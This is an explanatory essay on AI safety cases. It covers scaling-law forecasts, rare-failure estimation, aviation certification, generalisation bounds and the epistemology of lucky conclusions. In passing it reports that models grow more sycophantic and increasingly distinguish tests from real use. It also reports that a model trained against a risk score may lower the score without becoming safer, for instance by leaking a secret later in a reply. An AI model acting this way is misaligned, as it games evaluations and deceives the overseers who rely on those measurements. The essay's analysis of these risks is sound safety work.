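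Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A curve that predicts capability from training compute leaves out these gains unless the developer applied the same techniques, with the same effort, to every model used to fit the curve.

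### Are sudden abilities real?

The tasks on which models suddenly improve are the most worrying for an inability argument. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the idea that "scale brings intelligence" into two hypotheses. The weak one is that loss falls as a power law of compute. It is falsifiable, because loss could flatten out as developers add compute. But they find it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only because they think it is connected to ability. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that it can't be falsified in its current form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If the next model shows no new ability, someone who believes the hypothesis can still expect one from a larger model.

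They are right that such a hypothesis makes a poor scientific theory, but that doesn't mean a safety board may ignore it. Claim 2c is that success on these tasks will not jump before ten times A's compute, which denies the strong hypothesis for one ability over one range. This claim is falsifiable, but the decisive test is to train B, which requires the board's approval. The unfalsifiable hypothesis gives the developer no evidence for or against 2c, and the developer still has to support the claim.

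Some researchers think that the jumps are artefacts of how tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of the questions. At 70% per token it succeeds on 3%, and at 90% on 35%. A steady rise in accuracy per token can therefore look like a jump in the test score. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the apparent jump in GPT models' arithmetic ability disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The same team produced apparent jumps in vision models just by choosing a suitable metric.

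This explanation doesn't cover every case. Lourie and colleagues cite later work on breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent" whichever metric researchers use. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An attack that needs ten correct steps does no harm after nine, so the risk jumps even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. The metric argument is still useful for forecasting, because a developer who measures success on each step can see the skill improving before any complete attack succeeds. B's developer should do this, though it works only if the red team has correctly identified the steps.

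### When a fit misses a steeper term

B could reach the danger threshold without any sudden jump. Suppose that success on the proxy tasks comes from two sources, a common one that grows slowly with compute and a rare one that grows quickly. With x as compute relative to A's, let

success rate = 11% × x^0.28 + 1% × x^1.3

For the five tested models, this gives 3.0%, 4.2%, 5.8%, 8.2% and 12%, all within about 0.3 percentage points of the measured scores. If the developer used 1,000 tasks, the sampling error on the fourth score would be about 0.9 percentage points, so we can't distinguish this formula from the developer's power law using these tests. At ten times A's compute, however, this formula predicts 41% where the power law predicts 24%, which would put B over the 40% threshold.

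Canale proves that if performance follows a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, a straight line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes always predicts too little for larger ones. On these axes, a single power law is a straight line whose slope is its exponent. The slope of a sum is a weighted average of the exponents, and the weights shift towards the largest exponent as scale grows, so the curve bends upwards. In the example, the slope rises from 0.28 to about 1.3.

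Canale derived this for the effort needed to make a model safe, but the mathematics applies to any quantity of this form. With loss, the consequence for safety is the opposite. A floor is a power law with exponent zero, so a fit that leaves it out predicts too low a loss, which would overstate the next model's capability. The same kind of error with success rates understates it.

The theorem requires every term to be a power law with a positive coefficient, and success rates must eventually break that condition because they can't exceed 100%. B's formula would pass 100% at about 1,200 times A's compute, so the developer knows the formula fails by that point. The curve flattens as scores approach their maximum, so a fit to small models may predict scores that are too high for larger ones. Nobody can tell from five scores below 12% whether the upward bend or the flattening comes first.

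### From capability to harmful behaviour

An inability argument does not require predicting what a model will do with its abilities, but it still needs proxy tasks that track real ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give a reason to doubt that proxy tasks do this. Human scores on different tests of a skill tend to rise and fall together, which is evidence that the tests measure the same underlying ability. Researchers have much less evidence of this kind for language models. They also lack an account of what a model's abilities are for, which would help them choose tests.

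Once a model is capable of harm, the safety argument has to be about its behaviour, which scales much less regularly than loss. The trends vary across the studies that Canale collects. Larger models are more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Models trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) was unrelated to size within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one recent preprint, as a single family of vision models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, their reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while a form of visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Most of these comparisons cover two to five model sizes, too few to fit a curve with any confidence.

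Canale's own measurements are an early attempt to do better. In reused data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to bring an attacker's success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). This is good news, because the compute needed for defence grew more slowly than the model. In a pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct risky stated preferences grew as N^0.48 over the whole range, but the exponent between neighbouring sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models, as one would expect if a steeper term were taking over. The work is a single-author preprint with one training method per risk, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

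Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a smooth curve of good behaviour across model sizes might hold only for tests.

### From average behaviour to rare failure

A deployed model may answer billions of prompts, and a single bad answer could be enough to cause the gravest harms. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model help with something it should refuse. A test on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts during deployment would include about a hundred.

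Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of tests in which nothing went wrong. Most of the team works at Anthropic. For each query they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that with p as the highest probability among n queries,

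−log(−log p)

should rise in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

As an invented example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1.8% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst query in ten thousand will have a 14% chance and the worst in a hundred thousand a 37% chance, so a developer who saw nothing above 2% in testing would have good reason to worry.

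Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against results from 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average across settings, although many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

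These results are impressive for a method whose data contain no failures. But the test queries and "deployment" queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when users ask different things. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) doesn't extend the method much further. It uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to estimate the risk on the other 70%, which is only a little over twice as large.

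Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Using real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tried eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst case was too low in all eleven, which is hard to attribute to chance. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked that example because its error was large, and an offensive first word is a mild failure.

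They explain that the method assumes that the highest scores lie on a straight line out to the scale of deployment, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of query is rare enough to be missing from the test set, the line describes only the other queries. A better forecasting method can't fix this, because the other queries may carry no information about the missing kind. The same problem affects every evaluation that samples from expected use, and it is worst for misuse, where attackers deliberately look for unusual queries.

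Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores fall where the line predicts, with a safeguard meant to keep the training from improving the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

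The idea is attractive because it treats predictability as something to engineer into the model. But both the forecasts and the fine-tuning require an existing model, so they could help B's developer decide whether to release B, not whether to train it.

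## Does any theory connect neural network design to certification standards?

A certification standard sets out what a developer has to show before an authority or assessor accepts a system as safe enough. If a theory connected a neural network's design to such a standard, B's developer could use that theory instead of a fitted curve. Aviation is a good place to look for such a theory because its standards are strict and its regulators have spent years working out how to apply them to neural networks.

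European and American guidance for large aircraft requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means about 10^(−9) per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur about once per billion hours.

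### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If a given p makes this chance less than 5%, a clean record counts strongly against that p. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

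p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate of 0.3% at best, and demonstrating a rate of 10^(−9) per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. Flying continuously, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to log that many hours, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 340.

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about software. Butler and Finelli added that running several separately written versions side by side doesn't avoid the limit, because confirming that the versions fail independently at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running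 for another t hours without failing.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many prompts in parallel. Showing that fewer than one prompt in a hundred million produces a dangerous reply would take 300 million replies, none of them dangerous, which is expensive but possible. However, a person or program must reliably recognise dangerous replies, and the test would still miss the unusual prompts that attackers look for.

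### How aviation regulators approach neural networks

Regulators avoid the 3/n limit for ordinary software by not asking for its failure rate. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at the highest level and none at the lowest. Many of these objectives require engineers to trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements and the tests that check it. They can't do this for a trained network, because no individual weight implements a requirement.

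EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, looked for a substitute with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing vision systems for aircraft. Their two reports on design assurance for neural networks, from 2020 and 2021, proposed "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. For a network that finds runways in camera images, it works roughly as follows:

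1. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as types of runway, weather and time of day.
2. The developer collects data that cover those conditions, and keeps the data for training separate from the data for testing.
3. After training, engineers check that the network performs well on new images and stays stable when an image changes slightly.
4. They check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the version they trained.

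EASA developed this into a concept paper and published the second issue in March 2024. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. At that time EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, were still preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard for products that contain machine learning. This work concerns networks that stop learning before they enter service.

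Most of learning assurance is good engineering practice. EASA is more ambitious in one item of its concept paper, where it asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. If those bounds worked well, they would be the missing theory that connects network design to certification standards.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data. A simple version takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that training could produce any of M different networks, and that it produces one with no errors on n independent training examples. A network whose true error rate is ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any of the M candidates has an error rate of at least ε and still gets everything right is therefore at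 most M × e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives, with 95% confidence,

error rate ≤ (ln M + 3)/n

With M = 1, this reduces to the 3/n rule. The extra term, ln M, accounts for having used the same examples to choose the network.

For neural networks, the formula requires a very large number of examples. A small network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 11 million. If the network learns a million examples perfectly, the formula bounds its error rate at about 1,100%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A bound of 1% would take about 1.1 billion examples, and a bound of 10^(−9) would take about 10^16.

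The bound is a little better for large language models, because they are trained on many tokens per weight. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, it is 11%. But this figure assumes that the model predicted every training token correctly and that the tokens were independent, and both assumptions are far from true.

Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that bounds of this kind can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* observes that they still help explain why networks often generalise better with more data. Theorists can tighten the bounds by giving less weight to networks that training is unlikely to produce, or by counting only networks with a short description. With the second approach, guaranteeing an error rate of 1% from a million examples would require compressing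 the trained network's description to less than two kilobytes.

A developer can avoid the ln M term by testing the finished network on examples not used in training. Then M is 1 and the bound is useful, but it is the same as the ordinary testing rule and has the same limit. Engineers who need a stricter figure have to get it from the rest of the aircraft, for example by comparing the network's output with other instruments.

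All these bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The makers of a runway detector can try to ensure this by listing the conditions in which pilots may use it. Developers of a general-purpose model have no such list, and Nguyen writes that theory offers no generally robust way to tell when an input lies outside the training distribution.

Generalisation bounds also don't suit an inability argument, because they set an upper limit on a network's errors. A runway detector needs that, but B's developer needs a lower limit on B's errors in the proxy tasks, in order to cap its success rate.

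### What Europe requires of frontier developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains no counterpart to 10^(−9). Developers who sign it define their own tiers of systemic risk, mostly by what a model can do, and set criteria for which risks they will accept. They evaluate their models, allow a safety margin, and give the authorities a written justification for accepting the risk. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's governance framework contains a similar commitment, which evidently comes from this requirement.

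A developer can comply with the Code without a theory of failure rates, but it would need a theory of capability to know how large its safety margin should be. B's forecast of 24% is 16 percentage points below the danger threshold of 40%. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how far the forecast could be wrong, and the Code contains no method for working this out.

### What deep learning theory can predict

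In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic case that such a theory is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics, and point to a growing number of quantitative results about how networks train. They admit that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, and they describe "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" as a goal.

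One of the best-tested results concerns the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each training step. If the loss is pictured as a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the model's distance from the bottom by (1 − ηs), so when s is greater than 2/η, the model overshoots further every time. In experiments that use the whole dataset at each step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, and their equations closely match the path that the weights take. This theory supports a claim about the training process, but it implies nothing about whether the finished network will help someone build a weapon.

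Theorists can sometimes predict performance on new data too. If a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable weights, the weights hardly move during training, and training reduces to a solvable form of regression. Simon and colleagues report that the average error can then be predicted accurately for any target function, given the structure of the input data. But such a network doesn't adapt its internal features to the data, as practical networks do, so the theory's predictions of how much data a real network needs are often too high. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to this regime. If that holds up, the theory might one day help to estimate how much fine-tuning can improve a dangerous skill, an estimate that every inability argument requires.

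Rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones are the clearest practical success. Developers can't afford to try many learning rates on an expensive model, and under the usual conventions the best rate changes as networks get wider. Maximal update parameterisation (μP) sets how the learning rate and initial weights scale with width. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the best base rate then stays nearly constant, so developers can tune a narrow model and use the same value for a wide one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at practical sizes.

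μP does help B's developer a little. A developer who tunes every model in a series equally well removes one reason for a curve to bend, and one source of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws. But μP predicts which settings train a model well, and a well-trained model may be more dangerous.

An explanation of scaling exponents would bear more directly on claim 2c. Most candidate explanations trace the exponent to structure in the data. In one, the data lie on a surface with d dimensions. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each roughly N^(−1/d) across. If the error shrinks with the width of the patches, it falls as a power of N, and the exponent is smaller when d is larger. Others are based on how networks pack many features into few neurons, or on power laws in how often tasks need each skill. Simon and colleagues conclude that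 no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, and they list this among the problems they expect theorists to solve within a decade.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) claim to have a partial answer in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*. They study how a model's performance changes as the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps all go to infinity. They split the remaining error into three parts, one for each quantity, and put an upper bound on each part. From these bounds they derive power laws for data and model size. The exponents depend on properties such as how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and how rich a set of functions the network can represent.

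Even if their proofs and experiments are correct, they don't support claim 2c. An upper bound on error allows for a model that does far better than the bound, so the bound is again in the wrong direction. They also define emergent intelligence as the existence of a limit at infinite size, whereas B's board wants to know what happens at ten times A's compute. By their definition, models like GPT-2 show emergence and models like GPT-1 do not, but this doesn't determine which abilities a particular model will have.

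Even a theory that predicted exponents would leave most of the safety argument to be made, because it would strengthen only the link from compute to loss, which already has the best evidence. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. This is a sensible way to build a science of training, but certification is mostly about the worst case. They also accept that their mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

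### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict a safety property directly. According to one of its researchers, developers would track the structure a network acquires during training and turn it into advice for an algorithm that analyses the weights. The algorithm would estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and the developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC's guiding rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, an assumption that scaling laws depend on.

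The approach grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which studies "heuristic arguments". These are quite different from the rules of thumb in a safety case. A heuristic argument is a deduction that fills gaps by treating two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. For example, a random number below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by two. Known connections between the two raise this estimate by about 30%, and the corrected figure seems to agree with the data, although nobody has proved it.

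*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to simple neural networks with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these quantities, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network.

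For rare events, the method can estimate far smaller probabilities than 3/n would allow. With as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A tester who ran those 5,695 samples and saw no failure could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,900. The method continued to outperform the alternatives down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller than one in 570,000.

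The networks in these experiments were untrained and had four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and even those guarantees hold only on average over many networks. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling. When the team used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with standard training, perhaps because the weights of a partly trained network are no longer random.

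Moving to trained networks is the hard step. The ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimate. Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. ARC also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to avoid, and has spent little time on that recently. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director writes that nobody can currently use an analysis of GPT-5.6's workings to predict how often it solves simple maths problems. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

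If this research succeeded, reviewers of safety cases would have to trust an algorithm to interpret the explanations it produced. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because it is meant for an algorithm to read.

They would also have to account for the risk that the algorithm has overlooked an important connection between events, which Christiano and colleagues stress that their probabilities don't include. For example, if x being prime and x + 1 being prime are treated as independent events, the predicted number of pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime is over 5,000 below a million, and infinite in total with probability 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An estimated failure rate of 10^(−9) would therefore need a separate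 argument that the algorithm had missed nothing important, which would have the same form as the claim in a hazard analysis that the list of hazards is complete.

### Aviation software has no proven failure rate either

An AI developer could fairly object that aviation doesn't meet this standard itself. DO-178C prescribes a process, and nobody has shown that following it produces a failure rate of 10^(−9) per hour, or any other rate. The committee that wrote the guidelines warned safety assessors not to treat a software level as a failure rate. Regulators rely on DO-178C's good record, so it is an empirical heuristic too.

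The objection is correct but incomplete. No software industry can derive failure probabilities from its design rules, so it would be unreasonable to demand this of AI alone. People also rely on medicines whose mechanisms doctors only partly understand, and Nguyen cites medicine as a field where careful testing and monitoring make up for gaps in theory.

Engineers can partly explain how DO-178C reduces faults, though. When they trace every requirement to code and all code to a requirement, they find missing functions and code with no purpose. A reviewer can see how this removes faults and can repeat the check, although nobody knows how many faults it removes. Later researchers have tried to explain the standard's good record more fully, using the probability that a program has no faults at all. With learning assurance, a reviewer can follow much less of what happens inside the network. Nguyen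 similarly argues that testing in aeronautics makes sure a system respects constraints engineers already understand, while testing in AI substitutes for that understanding.

Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year on software that changes slowly, and investigators examine the serious failures. Even so, the whole fleet would need decades to accumulate three billion hours. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so no model can build a comparable record.

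AI developers can therefore cite aviation as a precedent for not quoting a failure rate they can't support. The precedent applies best to a product like the runway detector, which is a fixed network with a narrow job, other instruments to check it, and conditions of use that engineers can list. It doesn't help with claim 2c, because DO-178C has never required a reviewer to approve a program before anyone has written it.

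## If the system proves safe, was the safety case right or lucky?

Suppose B's board accepts claim 2c without a theory, the developer trains B, and B never causes the harm in question. The developer will probably say that the safety case was right, but a bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Philosophers have spent more than sixty years trying to explain what separates a belief that is true for good reason from one that is true by luck.

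### The stopped clock

Rushby borrows an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true, and she has a reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Few people would say that she knows the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked ten minutes later.

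Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used two cases to attack philosophers' common definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells them. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. She infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although she has no idea where Brown is. Jones has in fact sold the Ford and is driving a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. Rushby, in *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, describes the pattern in such cases as "bad luck" followed by "good luck". The bad luck makes one belief false, and the good luck makes the important one true anyway.

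The same thing could happen with B. Suppose the earlier formula with two sources of success, one common and one rare, is correct, so B succeeds on 41% of the proxy tasks, not the predicted 24%. Suppose also that the red team misjudged the danger threshold, and a model needs to succeed on 57% of the tasks, not 40%, before it can cause the harm. The developer told the board that B would stay 16 percentage points below the threshold, and it does, because the two 17-point errors cancel out.

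Claim 2, that B will succeed on fewer than 40% of the tasks, is false. Claim 1, that a model below 40% cannot cause the harm, is true but more cautious than necessary. The top claim is also true, but the argument doesn't support it because one of its two premises is false. Someone who checked only whether B had caused harm could not tell this safety case from a sound one.

If the red team had estimated the true threshold at 57% and deliberately subtracted 17 points to allow for a bad forecast, its caution would have worked as intended and the conclusion would not have been true by luck. The developer should then have included the margin in the safety case, so that reviewers could ask why 17 points were enough.

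### Harmless luck and luck in being right

Luck doesn't always undermine knowledge. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the bank's president. The teller is lucky to have this evidence, but she still knows who the robber is. The philosopher Mylan Engel called this evidential luck and contrasted it with veritic luck, in which the belief is true by luck, given the evidence. He argued that only veritic luck rules out knowledge.

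B's developer could have evidential luck too. Suppose an engineer forgets to stop a training run, and the resulting model has three times A's compute. Its score would be evidence about the range between A and B, and the mistake wouldn't weaken that evidence.

Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, makes the distinction more precise. He calls an event lucky if it happens but would not have happened in a wide range of similar situations with the same starting conditions. A true belief is veritically lucky if the same basis would have led to a false belief in many similar situations. Knowledge therefore requires epistemic safety, which means that a belief formed on the same basis could not easily have been false. Epistemic safety comes in degrees. An error that needs only a tiny change in circumstances counts more heavily against a belief than a remote one, just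 as a bullet that misses by inches is a luckier escape than one that misses by a yard.

A rival condition, sensitivity, requires that the person would have stopped believing the claim if it had been false. B's developer fails this test because the smaller models could have had the same scores even if B had been dangerous, and the developer would then have made the same forecast. But Pritchard points out that well-founded beliefs about things we haven't observed often fail it too, so he prefers epistemic safety. On his view, the test is how easily the forecast could have been wrong, not whether it could have been wrong at all.

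### Small changes that would have made the verdict false

We can test this by varying the circumstances a little while keeping the method fixed. In each case, the developer fits a power law to five scores and declares B harmless if the forecast is below 40%.

| Change | Forecast | B's actual success | Danger begins at | Is "B is not dangerous" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 41% | 57% | Yes |
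| The rare source of success grows faster (exponent 1.6, not 1.3) | 24% | 61% | 57% | No |
| New tools or prompts raise B's success by half | 24% | 61% | 57% | No |
| The red team was right about the threshold | 24% | 41% | 40% | No |

Changing the exponent moves each of the five test scores by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer would have had almost the same evidence and reached the same verdict about a dangerous model. In the last row, the verdict is false because the red team did its job better.

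Each change could have an ordinary cause. B's training data might include more examples of a rare skill, the developer might train B longer on tasks with many steps, or users might find better prompts after release. Lourie and colleagues' comparison suggests that even a test's setup can affect whether its scores follow a steady trend.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies epistemic safety to the outputs of trained models and finds that a simple numerical measure can't determine which changes count as small. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, many pixels of a chest X-ray change, although the situation is almost the same. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, and the two images would be identical even though the situations are very different. Vandenburgh suggests counting a situation as close when it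 is probable enough. By that standard, changes to data, training and tools are close, because developers make them with almost every new model. Unless B's developer can show that these changes don't affect the curve, the forecast isn't epistemically safe.

### When every premise is true

Luck may still be involved even if the developer is right about everything and no errors cancel out, as would be the case if B does succeed on 24% of the tasks and danger does begin at 40%.

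In an example from Alvin Goldman, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is fine, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at almost any other building nearby. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. Most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined did not scale predictably. A developer whose extrapolation proves correct may likewise have picked one of the few curves that hold, though B's five clean scores are some evidence that its curve is better than most.

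Pritchard concedes that the intuition that someone lacks knowledge is weaker here than in Gettier's cases. It is weaker still when the threat never materialises. In an example by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, she would have secretly poisoned the water. Neta and Rohrbaugh say the drinker knows the water is pure, but Pritchard denies it because the same evidence could easily have misled the drinker. The near miss matters to a safety board whoever is right about the word "knows", because the board will want to use the same method again.

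Pritchard's version of the condition suits methods that are used repeatedly, because it counts every false belief that the same basis would produce, including beliefs about other claims. He imagines someone who believes a mathematical theorem because of a coin toss. The theorem could not have been false, but the coin would soon have led to a false belief about some other statement. Likewise, if no language model could cause the harm, the claim that B can't cause it would be true however bad the argument was. The board would still have reason to reject the method, because it might lead to a false conclusion about the next model or another kind of harm. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that his condition still has trouble with claims that could not have been false.

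### Success through competence

Ernest Sosa approaches the same problem through skill. He imagines an archer who aims an arrow well, but one gust blows it off course and another blows it back. The shot is skilful and hits the target, but it doesn't hit because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a success "apt" when it is due to competence, and he treats knowledge as apt true belief. The two gusts closely match B's two errors. Even if the developer fitted the curve impeccably, that skill doesn't explain why the conclusion is true.

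*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies Sosa's distinction to language models that tried to make computer programs run faster. About 72% of their changes succeeded, but only 41% of their explanations matched what was happening in the machine. In one case, a model recommended a change to reduce slow memory accesses, and the program ran faster, but for a different reason. The study covers only two kinds of task, but it illustrates how someone can have a good record with a rule while being wrong about why it works, and so won't recognise the conditions in which it will stop working.

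Pritchard came to think that knowledge requires ability as well as epistemic safety. He had earlier tried to define it by safety alone, according to Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. He changed his view because of a thought experiment in which a demon alters the facts so that a person's beliefs always come true. The beliefs could not easily have been false, but the believer deserves no credit for that. The nearest AI equivalent would be a security team that quietly blocks every dangerous use of a company's models. The company's claims that its deployed models cause no harm would keep coming true because of the team and not because of the company's forecasts, so the safety case should be about the team.

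### Should a safety case be indefeasible?

Rushby argues that Alice's justification in the stopped-clock example was too weak. If hers were a safety case, a reviewer would fault her for ignoring the hazard of a broken clock and ask her for more evidence. He therefore requires indefeasibility, which means that the people responsible have searched so thoroughly for defeaters that they can't imagine any new information that would change their minds.

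Some philosophers have used indefeasibility to define knowledge. Rushby makes it a criterion of justification instead, because knowledge requires truth and only an omniscient reviewer could be sure that a claim is true. A review board can check whether engineers looked for flaws in their evidence, but it has no way to check the claim except through evidence.

Kaas and Habli (2024) are more willing to speak of knowledge. In *Assuring AI safety*, they argue that a good safety case gives its readers fallible knowledge that a system is acceptably safe. The knowledge is fallible because its justification doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. They say infallible knowledge is impossible for AI because a trained system may not do what its developers intended, its inner workings are opaque, and people will use it in settings that nobody has listed. To deal with Gettier's problem, they also require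 the justification to come from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs.

The two views are closer than they sound. Rushby also accepts that no safety case can provide certainty, and Kaas and Habli distinguish infallibility from indefeasibility. They differ over how to guard against luck. Rushby's approach is more useful to a reviewer, because a reviewer looking for defeaters would at least ask whether the clock is running. Kaas and Habli's extra condition doesn't clearly exclude Alice's lucky belief, since reading a clock is usually a reliable process.

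The strongest objection to Rushby is that nobody can meet his standard for AI. He largely concedes this, writing that indefeasible insight is credible only where both the system and its surroundings are fully predictable, as in traditional aircraft. The standard may also be too strict in principle, because some true information is misleading. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a librarian's patron sees Tom Grabit steal a book. Unknown to the patron, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin was in the library. Hearing this would shake the patron's confidence until he learned that the mother is delusional and the twin doesn't exist. A faulty study that seemed to show the curve bending could cast doubt on a safety case in the same way. Rushby's practical answer is that reviewers should record such challenges and the reasons for rejecting them.

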